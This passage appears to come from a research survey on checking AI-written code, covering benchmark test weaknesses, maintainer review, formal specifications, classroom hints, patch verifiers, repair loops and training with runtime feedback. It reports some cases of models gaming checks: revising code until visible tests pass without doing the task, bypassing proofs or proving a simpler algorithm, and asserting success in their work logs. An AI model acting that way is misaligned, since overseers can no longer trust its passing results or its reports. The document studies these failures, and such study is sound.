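These percentages measure different things. The *UTBoost* figure covers only tasks already known to have weak tests, so it would be much lower for the whole benchmark. A patch that differs from the developers' fix may still be correct. When researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches, they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Running those 51 again would not help, because there is no adequate statement of what the program should do.

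As Wu and colleagues point out, adding tests can only shrink the set of patches that pass, and some of the rejected patches may be correct. Yu and colleagues found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, their new tests depended on details of the developers' fix, and they corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. When they left those tasks out, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

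Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others. The systems had submitted their patches by the end of 2025, so current models may have a lower error rate.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. Some tests are so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, while others reject working solutions for lacking details that were not in the task description. OpenAI had previously recommended the benchmark but withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

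A model can also satisfy the tests without doing what the user wanted, especially if it revises its program until the tests pass. Wu and colleagues report that revision increased the number of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches that passed visible, model-written tests from 229 to 251. Among these, the number that failed a hidden evaluation rose from 50 to 64, so revision produced eight more patches that passed both and fourteen more that passed only the visible tests.

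### Working code that maintainers would not accept

A project's maintainers also care whether they can understand and change a patch later. The evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches, even after an adjustment for their strictness.

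For this adjustment, the maintainers also reviewed human patches that the projects had accepted, without knowing who had written each patch. They approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50% of the human level. On this scale, models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by tests.

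The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, and others only for poor style or ignoring the project's standards. An earlier review by METR (2025) also checked for missing tests and documentation. The 2026 study tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave the models no chance to respond to comments as a human developer would, so it did not measure how many patches a current agent could get accepted after a round of review.

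Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells coding agents. Project maintainers wrote the standards that each solution had to meet. One task was to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a program. On a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output:

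```
LOG_WARNING() << "You are opting in...\n";
std::cerr << "The only legit use case...\n";
```

The user sees the right message, so a test of the output passes. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of the message will go to the file and the rest will still go to the screen. A reviewer can explain this in a sentence, and a tester could also write a check for it, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

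Ordinary tests of whether a feature works also miss security flaws, though security tests can catch some of them. Kadam tested current models on SusVibes, a benchmark based on real projects, and found that agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Bavota, 2026) sorts the problems that developers attributed to AI-written code into 87 types, many of which go beyond functional bugs.

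But reviewers do not always agree. In an older study that Wu and colleagues describe, five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. A written objection to a design may therefore reflect a reviewer's preference, and the author can better judge whether it does if the reviewer gives a reason.

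### What formal proof adds

A formal proof can cover every allowed input at once. Proving the list function correct, for example, would require showing that its result is always in ascending order. The proof would fail at the conversion to a set, even if nobody had thought to test [6, 8, 1].

But a proof establishes only what its specification requires, and that may be too little. An empty list satisfied GPT-4's specification for shared elements, and this case is not unusual. If a sorting specification requires only ascending order, a function that returns [1, 2, 3] for every input satisfies it. The specification must also require the result to contain exactly the same items as the input, including repeats.

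*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programs satisfied a formal specification without doing what the task asked. Experts wrote specifications for 77 classical algorithms, and models wrote programs with proofs. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, 55.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's solutions passed the checker. Only 40.3% also passed a check in which a second model compared them with the written task.

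In some of the other solutions, the model had bypassed the proof. In others, it had proved a simpler algorithm than the one named in the task. For example, a model could leave out a step that makes a data structure faster, because the formal specification covered the answers but not the speed. Only the written task description included the speed requirement.

Newer models can prove much more, so these rates do not reflect current ability. But a better prover does not correct a wrong specification. Zhao and colleagues cite a report of specification errors in 10% of Verina, another benchmark for verified programs, even though its creators had tested the specifications.

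### Hints and failing tests in a classroom

A valid test may not help someone who cannot work out from it what went wrong. This may be one reason the 215 students in Heickal and Lan's classroom study did better with written hints than with generated tests. The data cover 6,693 submissions for 43 problems in autumn 2025. Heickal and Lan assigned the type of help at random and changed the assignment between weekly labs.

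GPT-4o-mini wrote both the hints and the tests. Each hint had to explain one important issue without suggesting code or giving a test, and each test had to give an input and the expected output without explaining the failure.

| Measure | No extra help | Generated test | Written hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 4,067 | 1,605 | 1,021 |
| Next submission passed more of the course's tests | 31.4% | 32.7% | 34.5% |
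| Odds of eventually solving the problem, relative to no help | 1 | About 1.2 | 2.33 |
| Rate of success at each further attempt, relative to no help | 1 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The higher odds with hints are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), while the small difference for tests could easily be (p = 0.40). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio of 2.33 does not make success 2.33 times as likely. If 80% of students would solve a problem without help, an odds ratio of 2.33 would raise that to about 90%.

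The effect on the next submission was much weaker and could be due to chance. Hints may have helped students over several attempts without improving their work immediately. Heickal and Lan's caution that their results are associations applies here too, because students who failed more often also received more help.

The hints also seem to have been better than the tests. GPT-4.1 rated 442 of the hints and found 92.5% helpful, 5.4% vague and 2.0% incorrect, though the study reports no human check of these ratings. Only 66% of the tests were valid. A hint such as "check what happens with zero" can help without giving the correct output, but a test has to include it, and GPT-4o-mini often got it wrong.

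The study therefore compares mostly good hints with tests that were often bad, so it cannot show that words are better than reliable tests. However, test quality does not fully explain the results. Students who received valid tests had higher pass rates than those who received invalid ones, but they did not need fewer further submissions. Heickal and Lan suggest giving students an explanation along with the test.

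### Whether models have the same difficulty as beginners

Current models can probably use a counterexample much better than a beginner can. When given a counterexample and the violated requirement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected nearly all its answers in Hall and Eiers' hemodialysis study. A beginner may not know how to trace a program on a given input, but a capable model can often trace a short one without running it.

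GPT-4o-mini also wrote the critiques in Dai and colleagues' repair experiment. When it had not seen a solution, the models repaired more programs with test results than with its critiques, the reverse of the classroom result. But the feedback went to models instead of students, and the tests came from the benchmark instead of GPT-4o-mini. Nobody has given students and models the same hints and the same valid tests, so we cannot tell how much of the reversal comes from the reader.

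Very small models may be more like the students. In İşcan's main experiment, failed test cases only offset the harm of showing a small model its failed program. But the reasons may differ, since small models tend to copy the code they are shown, while the students seem to have had trouble working out what caused a wrong output.

A student or a model that trusts an invalid test may change correct code to match the test's wrong expected answer. Coding agents face this risk whenever they write their own tests, because the misunderstanding that caused a bug in their code can also lead them to write a wrong expected answer.

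### What a sentence can add to a failing test

For the faulty date function, a test can show that it rejects 31 December. A reviewer can explain that Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the second condition needs brackets around its two checks on the day. The first condition has the same mistake, but it does no harm there because no month has more than 31 days, so no test of the function's results could reveal it. A programmer who knows the reason for the failure can correct both lines.

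A reviewer can also state in words the rule behind a single case. A failing test of `urlize()` would expose one web address that Django handles wrongly. A reviewer could write that every function that reverses `escape()` must recognise its new output, so the repairer knows to look for other functions with the same fault. Someone still has to check the rule, since a wrong one could lead to changes throughout the project.

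When nobody has decided how a program should behave, a maintainer may be able to settle the question in a sentence. The researchers who could not classify 51 patches already knew inputs on which each patch behaved differently from the developers' fix, but they did not know whether those differences mattered to the project. A maintainer's answer could become the expected result of a new test.

Reviewers can also set priorities. A test suite reports lost data and a misplaced comma alike as failures, unless its author has marked one as more serious. Lu and colleagues had maintainers separate essential requirements from those that would merely improve a patch. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a patch that misses any essential requirement scores zero, however well it does on the rest. The maintainers therefore decide which failures matter, even when a program does the checking.

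General advice about quality is much less useful. Kadam found that when models had a single attempt, asking them for better code increased the number of problems an automatic analyser reported and left other measures of quality almost unchanged. Generating several programs and using the analyser to help choose one usually did at least as well as self-criticism or a reviewer agent with the same number of model calls. Those methods give the model no new information about the project, whereas a maintainer can point out that `LOG_WARNING()` may one day write to a file.

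## How can written feedback and execution be combined, and what is gained?

Developers can combine written feedback with execution when choosing among finished programs, repairing a failed one or training a model. The combination helps most when each source supplies something the other lacks. A critic that only rewords an error message for an equally capable repairer adds work with little benefit.

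### Choosing among finished patches

A coding agent that attempts the same issue many times often produces a correct patch among many wrong ones, and the correct one then has to be selected. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *R2E-Gym*, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that they trained on successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue. With 26 attempts, at least one patch was correct for 64.4% of the issues, which is the highest score that any method of choosing among these patches could reach.

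One of the two verifiers runs code. A trained testing agent explores the project and writes a script of about ten tests for the reported problem. The verifier also runs the project's existing regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. A patch that passes fewer regression tests than the best candidate scores 0. Any other patch scores one point for each new test it passes.

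The other verifier is execution-free. A 14-billion-parameter model reads the issue, the patch and the log of the agent's work, and then predicts YES or NO. Its score lies between 0 and 1:

s_EF = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

The combined score is

s_H = Top_n(s_EF) + s_EB

where s_EB is the score from the tests. Top_n keeps the reading score for the n patches that the execution-free verifier rates highest and removes all the others. The comparison of regression tests comes after this removal.

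Suppose that n is 4, that the project has 50 regression tests, and that five patches get the following invented scores.

| Patch | Reading score | Regression tests passed | New tests passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 50 | 8 | 8.81 |
| B | 0.93 | 50 | 7 | 7.93 |
| C | 0.62 | 50 | 8 | 8.62 |
| D | 0.88 | 48 | 9 | 0.88 |
| E | 0.15 | 50 | 9 | Removed |

Patch A is the correct one, and it fails two of the new tests only because those tests are faulty. Selecting by tests alone would give E, since D loses nine points for breaking two old features. Selecting by reading score alone would give B. Combining the two removes E. A and C then tie on the tests, and A is selected for its higher reading score. Because the reading score never exceeds 1, it can break a tie but cannot outweigh a test.

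On SWE-bench Verified, the tests alone scored 43.7%, the execution-free verifier alone 42.8%, and the two together 51.0%. The combination found a correct patch for 79% of the issues that had one, compared with 68% for the tests alone. These scores are from an open model released in April 2025. Leading systems now score far higher, so the differences between the methods are more informative than the scores.

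The two verifiers failed for different reasons. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests separated the best correct patches from the best wrong ones. Many tests passed on the original faulty code, and many others contained mistakes that made them fail on the correct patch. For a few issues, up to 10% of the tests favoured a wrong patch over every correct one. The reading score could separate patches that the tests left tied, and the removal step limited the damage from bad tests. Without that step, the combination scored 49.8%.

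The execution-free verifier relied heavily on the agent's log. When Jain and colleagues trained a version on the final patch alone, the score fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. They also examined a wrong patch to SymPy, a mathematics library, that the verifier had classified as correct. The model's attention was highest on passages where the agent claimed success, such as "Great! The fix works."

This is good evidence that the verifier used the log, but weaker evidence that the commentary misled it in general. Attention is only a rough guide to what caused a prediction. The log also contains the output of commands the agent ran, so an "execution-free" verifier still has access to the results of earlier runs.

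Regression tests supplied more than half of the gain, raising the execution-free verifier's score from 42.9% to 47.4% before any new tests were written. Extra tests also helped more than extra patches. Going from 16 to 21 patches per issue raised the combined score from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more rounds of test writing raised it to 49.3% and usually cost less.

### Stronger verifiers that only read

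Later execution-free verifiers outperformed generated tests. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter verifier and used it to choose among 32 attempts per issue. The table compares it with verifiers from two earlier systems, Agentless and DeepSWE.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.6% | 67.0% |
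| Agentless, with tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, with tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE, execution-free | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM, execution-free | 62.0% | 74.6% |

SWE-RM judges patches without running code, but it learned from execution, because Shum and colleagues used test results to label its training logs. It can also read much longer logs. A version limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the attempts, and Qwen3-Coder-Max reached 67.4% when that version chose among its attempts. A version with room for 256,000 tokens could score them all, and the result rose to 74.4%. Earlier verifiers may therefore have been weaker partly because they could not fit long logs. The main comparison has no result for SWE-RM combined with tests, so it is unclear how much tests would still add to a verifier this strong.

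A written checklist offers another way to judge patches. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each project and list what a good patch must do. GPT-5 then marked each patch against the list. The score is

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 if the patch meets item i and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the item's importance from 1 to 3. Like a test, the checklist sets its conditions before anyone looks at the patches, but it can include conditions that are hard to run, such as keeping the change small.

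Using the checklists to choose among 16 patches per issue from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model yielded a correct patch for 54.2% of issues. Tests written by the same Claude model reached 49.0%, and GPT-5's direct judgement of each patch reached 50.2%. Random selection would have scored 39.6%, and perfect selection 65.6%.

Some patches passed the official tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. In a sample of 100 issues, GPT-5 classified 54% of these patches' failed items as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual input. The other 46% were redundant, too specific or mistaken. A failed item is therefore a good reason to re-examine a patch that passes the tests, but not enough to reject it. *Dockerless* (June 2026) instead describes a verifier that explores the repository before judging each patch.

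### What choosing costs

Choosing among patches can use more tokens than writing them. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured token use in a combined workflow with 16 patches per issue from the DeepSWE agent. Writing the patches took about 850,000 tokens per issue, and choosing among them took 1,035,000. In the choosing step, the execution-free verifier used about 827,000 tokens because it had to read every log, and writing tests took about 208,000.

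LatentSift avoids most of this reading. As the agent works, its model computes internal states, which are long lists of numbers. LatentSift compares these with the states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 unsuccessful runs and discards the half of the patches that look least like successes. Only the remaining patches go on to the tests and the execution-free verifier. This cut the number of tokens used to choose a patch to 392,000, while the share of issues solved barely changed, from 59.3% to 60.1%.

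On a second agent, LatentSift roughly halved the cost and solved 47.7% of issues, while the four verifiers it could replace solved 46.6% to 49.7%. It needs access to the model's internal states, which users of commercial models do not normally have. Another option is to compare patches in small groups. According to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), this removes the need for reliable absolute scores but takes more calls to the verifier.

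### Explaining a failed test before repair

A critic can also explain a single program's test results before the repairer tries again. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) measures what such explanations add by combining three kinds of feedback. Compiler messages were always present. Test results were absent, partial or complete, and written feedback was absent, from a simulated novice or from a simulated expert, which gives nine combinations. Each model had up to ten rounds of repair on each of 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks.

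GPT-4o wrote both the novice and the expert feedback. The novice feedback mostly restated the compiler and test output in prose, and GPT-4o had no solution to consult when writing it. For the expert feedback, it compared the faulty program with the correct reference solution and described the changes needed. Han, Hwang and colleagues checked that the expert feedback did not leak the reference code, but describing the changes can still reveal much of the answer.

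The table shows the share of tasks that four of the models solved within ten rounds.

| Feedback, besides compiler messages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Qwen1.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 45.4% | 41.6% | 32.0% |
| Novice | 50.8% | 45.4% | 41.6% | 32.0% |
| All tests | 67.6% | 64.8% | 46.1% | 45.3% |
| All tests and novice | 69.6% | 70.8% | 56.6% | 54.3% |
| Expert | 82.3% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 75.9% |
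| All tests and expert | 86.2% | 91.8% | 85.6% | 57.1% |

The novice's comments didn't help without test results, probably because most programs compiled, so the novice had nothing to explain. With test results, the comments added 2 points for GPT-4o and 10.5 for DeepSeek-Coder. DeepSeek-Coder had barely improved with the raw results alone, so it seems to have needed an explanation of them, much like the students in Heickal and Lan's classroom. GPT-4o, which played the novice, may also have added some understanding that a weaker repairer lacked.

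When the critic has already seen a solution, as in Dai and colleagues' repair experiment, the results show what written feedback can convey, but not what a reviewer who hasn't seen one could find out.

Adding all the tests to the expert's comments raised the two strongest models' scores by 4 to 5 points, barely changed DeepSeek-Coder's, and lowered Qwen1.5's by nearly 19 points. Han, Hwang and colleagues suspect that weaker models cannot handle such complex feedback, so a weaker model may do better with one clear comment than with all the available feedback.

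Training a model to use one combination of feedback did not prepare it for the others. ReflectionCoder 6.7B, a version of DeepSeek-Coder trained to repair programs using full test results and simple explanations, solved 50.4% of the tasks with that combination, compared with 48.2% for the original model. With the expert's comments and no tests, it solved 79.1%, compared with 82.8% for the original.

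These gains may be overstated. The complete test results came from the same tests used for the final score. The gains were also not compared with those from resampling, so they may come partly from extra attempts. The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones probably need less help with test output.

### Repairing an English version of the program

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NL-Debugging*, moved the repair itself into English. Their method has four steps:

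1. The model translates the faulty program into a sketch, which is a detailed description in ordinary language of how the program works.
2. A computer runs the program on the visible tests and returns the inputs, the expected outputs and the actual outputs.
3. The model analyses the failure and corrects the sketch.
4. The model writes a new program from the corrected sketch.

The loop repeats until the program passes the visible tests or five rounds are complete. The program then counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues used 600 competition problems, 300 from APPS and 300 from the website Codeforces. The table gives the share of all 600 that each method solved, calculated from the paper's results for each difficulty level.

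| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 26.5% | 36.7% | 19.7% |
| Rewrite the code from the test results | 33.7% | 50.8% | 21.8% |
| Trace the code by hand, then rewrite it | 37.7% | 55.2% | 23.5% |
| Explain the code, then rewrite it | 39.0% | 55.2% | 25.2% |
| Correct an English sketch, then write new code | 41.8% | 58.7% | 28.5% |

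Explaining the code before rewriting it added 3 to 5 points over using test results alone, and working through a sketch added about 3 more. Execution was still essential, because the sketch method did clearly worse without test results.

The sketch may help by getting the model away from its failed code. Programs rewritten from a sketch differed from the failed ones by 1.6 to 2.4 times as many structural edits as programs repaired directly in code. Programs that improved a lot had also changed a lot, but this proves little, since a program that hardly changes can hardly improve. GPT-4o-mini solved more problems with sketches in ordinary prose (41.8%) than with pseudocode (35.5%), which keeps much of the structure of the code.

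Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with resampling, which also moves a model away from its failed code. Each round of their method takes more steps than a direct rewrite, so a fair comparison would give resampling the same number of tokens. The experiment shows that these 2024 models could make good use of English when repairing algorithms, but not that translating a program into English is the way to get a correct one with the fewest tokens.

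### A critic who knows no more than the repairer

An explanation may add nothing when the critic is as unfamiliar with the problem as the repairer. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, tested this with five programming languages designed as jokes or puzzles, such as Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Models have seen little code in these languages. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python but very few in the five languages.

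In one condition, a model wrote a program, received the interpreter's output and tried again, for up to five rounds. The output included the expected and actual results and any error message. In another condition, a critic read the same output and the failed program and gave advice in English, without writing code. Adding the critic doubled the number of model calls in each round. The table shows how many of the 400 problems (80 in each language) each model solved, converted from the published percentages.

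| Model | Interpreter output | Interpreter output and critic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 13 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0 |

The critic did not raise any model's score in any language. Sharma and Chopra report no statistically significant difference between the two conditions (p = 0.80), so the safest reading is that the critic doubled the cost without helping. They suggest that a critic unfamiliar with the language adds noise to an exact error message.

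The interpreter's output itself seems to have helped. GPT-5.4 solved 17 problems in up to five rounds with it, but only 10 in eight independent attempts without feedback. However, all these numbers are close to zero and come from languages that almost nobody uses for real work. In ConvCodeWorld, GPT-4o's explanations of Python errors helped models that were weaker at Python. Together, the two studies suggest that a critic is worth adding when it understands something the repairer does not.

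### Training a model on runtime feedback

Feedback during training can improve a model's first attempts, so that it needs less correction later. Imitation learning from language feedback does this by training a model on repairs that pass the tests. Hübotter and colleagues developed a method that also learns from the failures, called self-distillation policy optimization. It works as follows:

1. The model writes several programs for a task.
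2. A computer runs them and returns text about each failure, such as "division by zero", the line number and the input that caused it.
3. The same model receives the task again, this time with the feedback. If one of its other attempts succeeded, it sees that solution too. In this role the model is called the self-teacher.
4. The self-teacher does not write a new program. It goes through the original one token by token and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token, knowing what it now knows.
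5. Training makes the model more likely to write the tokens that the self-teacher prefers and less likely to write those it would now avoid, even when the model sees only the task.

For each token, the strength and direction of the push are

A = log [P(token | task, feedback, earlier tokens) / P(token | task, earlier tokens)]

In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote `list(range(1, n + 1))` to list the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." If the probability of writing `+ 1` falls from 0.9 to 0.3 after the model sees this comment, then A is log(0.3/0.9), or about -1.1, and training discourages that token. A is 0 for a token whose probability stays the same. The method makes the same comparison for likely alternatives to each token, so it can also encourage a better choice.

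Ordinary reinforcement learning from pass/fail verdicts cannot single out the mistake in a program. In the version that Hübotter and colleagues used for comparison, every token in a program gets the same value: the program's reward minus the average reward of its group. If two of eight programs pass, each token in a failed program gets 0 - 0.25 = -0.25, including the correct ones. If all eight fail, every token gets 0.

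Qwen3-8B was trained on 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench. It solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after training on verdicts and 48.8% after self-distillation. Self-distillation needed a quarter as many generated programs as training on verdicts to reach 41.2%. Training on the self-teacher's successful programs, which resembles imitation learning, reached 42.7%. The feedback came from half of each problem's tests and the final score from all of them, so the result is better evidence about learning a given set of problems than about performance on new ones.

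Runtime output was not enough to produce this gain. After 60 steps of training, the researchers compared what the self-teacher had seen.

| What the self-teacher saw | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Runtime output | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed program | 44.5% |

The output seems to have supplied information about what went wrong, and the successful attempt about what works. Adding the failed program to the prompt made the result worse. With it, 30% of the new programs the self-teacher wrote produced the same output as the failed one, compared with 10% without it. Gumaan and Verma found similar copying in repair loops.

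The method depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. Compared with training on verdicts, it did clearly better with larger models, only slightly better with the smallest Qwen3 model, and worse with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It adds little computation because the self-teacher only reprocesses existing programs.

Later results are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) repeated the coding comparison with the same amount of randomness in the model's answers as in the original experiment. Self-distillation led by only 0.4 points in average accuracy (64.3% to 63.9%), but by more on a second measure (0.467 to 0.411). *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) reports that two related methods did not help an agent that repairs code over many steps, and that one of them removed nearly all the variety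 from the agent's behaviour. *OPRD* (2026) proposes a more selective design for long coding tasks, in which the model imitates its verified successes and uses written reminders only when learning from its failures.

### Adding a reader's score to the reward

Developers can also combine tests with an execution-free verifier during training. Shum and colleagues added the score s from one such verifier, SWE-RM, to a test-based reward. The agent received 1 + s if its patch passed the tests, s if the patch failed, and s - 0.5 if the agent never finished. Two failed patches with scores of 0.6 and 0.1 would therefore earn different rewards, whereas tests alone would give them the same reward.

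On SWE-bench Verified, an agent trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of issues in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% for one trained with the tests alone. An agent trained with SWE-RM's score alone improved quickly at first but ended with a lower score than the one trained with the combined reward.

Training with a poorly calibrated verifier, one whose scores do not match the actual chance of success, worked much worse than training with tests alone. Shum and colleagues had two early verifiers that were about equally good at choosing patches, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. One supported steady training, but the other was poorly calibrated and made training collapse. Choosing a patch requires only that the best one score highest, while training uses every score. On a set of issues in several programming languages, the agent trained with a poorly calibrated verifier solved 21.0%,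 compared with 33.3% for tests alone and 35.7% for the combination.

### A procedure for writing and repairing code

The steps below draw on separate experiments, none of which tested the whole sequence.

1. Run the compiler and the existing tests before asking a model for its opinion. They need no model tokens, and they accounted for more than half of R2E-Gym's gain from adding execution. Then write a test for the new behaviour and make sure that it fails on the old code, because a test that already passes cannot show that the repair worked.

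2. If a test fails, give the repairer the input, the expected output and the actual output. A capable model usually needs no critic at this stage. A trace may help if the fault looks like a slip in the code, since traces beat resampling on BigCodeBench but not on competition problems.

3. Ask for a written explanation if that repair fails, or if the repairer is much weaker than the available critic. The critic should know something that the repairer does not, such as how the rest of the project works. If the requirement is unclear, ask the user. Give a weak repairer one clear comment at a time.

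4. Resample if the new program is nearly the same as the failed one, if its whole approach is wrong, or if the model is very small. Leave the failed program out of the prompt. On very difficult problems, Hübotter and colleagues found that long conversations worked better when they kept the feedback and dropped the earlier attempts. Even so, resampling solved 41.5% of the hardest problems within 2,750 attempts and the conversations only 35.6%. For very small models, İşcan's results favour leaving out the failed tests as well.

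5. If several different programs pass, use an execution-free verifier to choose among them, preferably with a checklist written in advance. This step is expensive, since reading 16 logs can use as many tokens as producing them. It is wasted if none of the programs is correct, or if the tests have already left only one.

6. Base acceptance on tests that the repairer has not seen and cannot edit, and leave the final decision to the person responsible for the software. If a reviewer claims that the program fails on some input, run that input before rejecting the program. This costs little and can expose a false alarm, which matters because even OpenAI's reviewer, trained to avoid false alarms, prompted a change with only about half of its comments. If the objection concerns the design or a missing requirement, a maintainer has to decide whether it is right.
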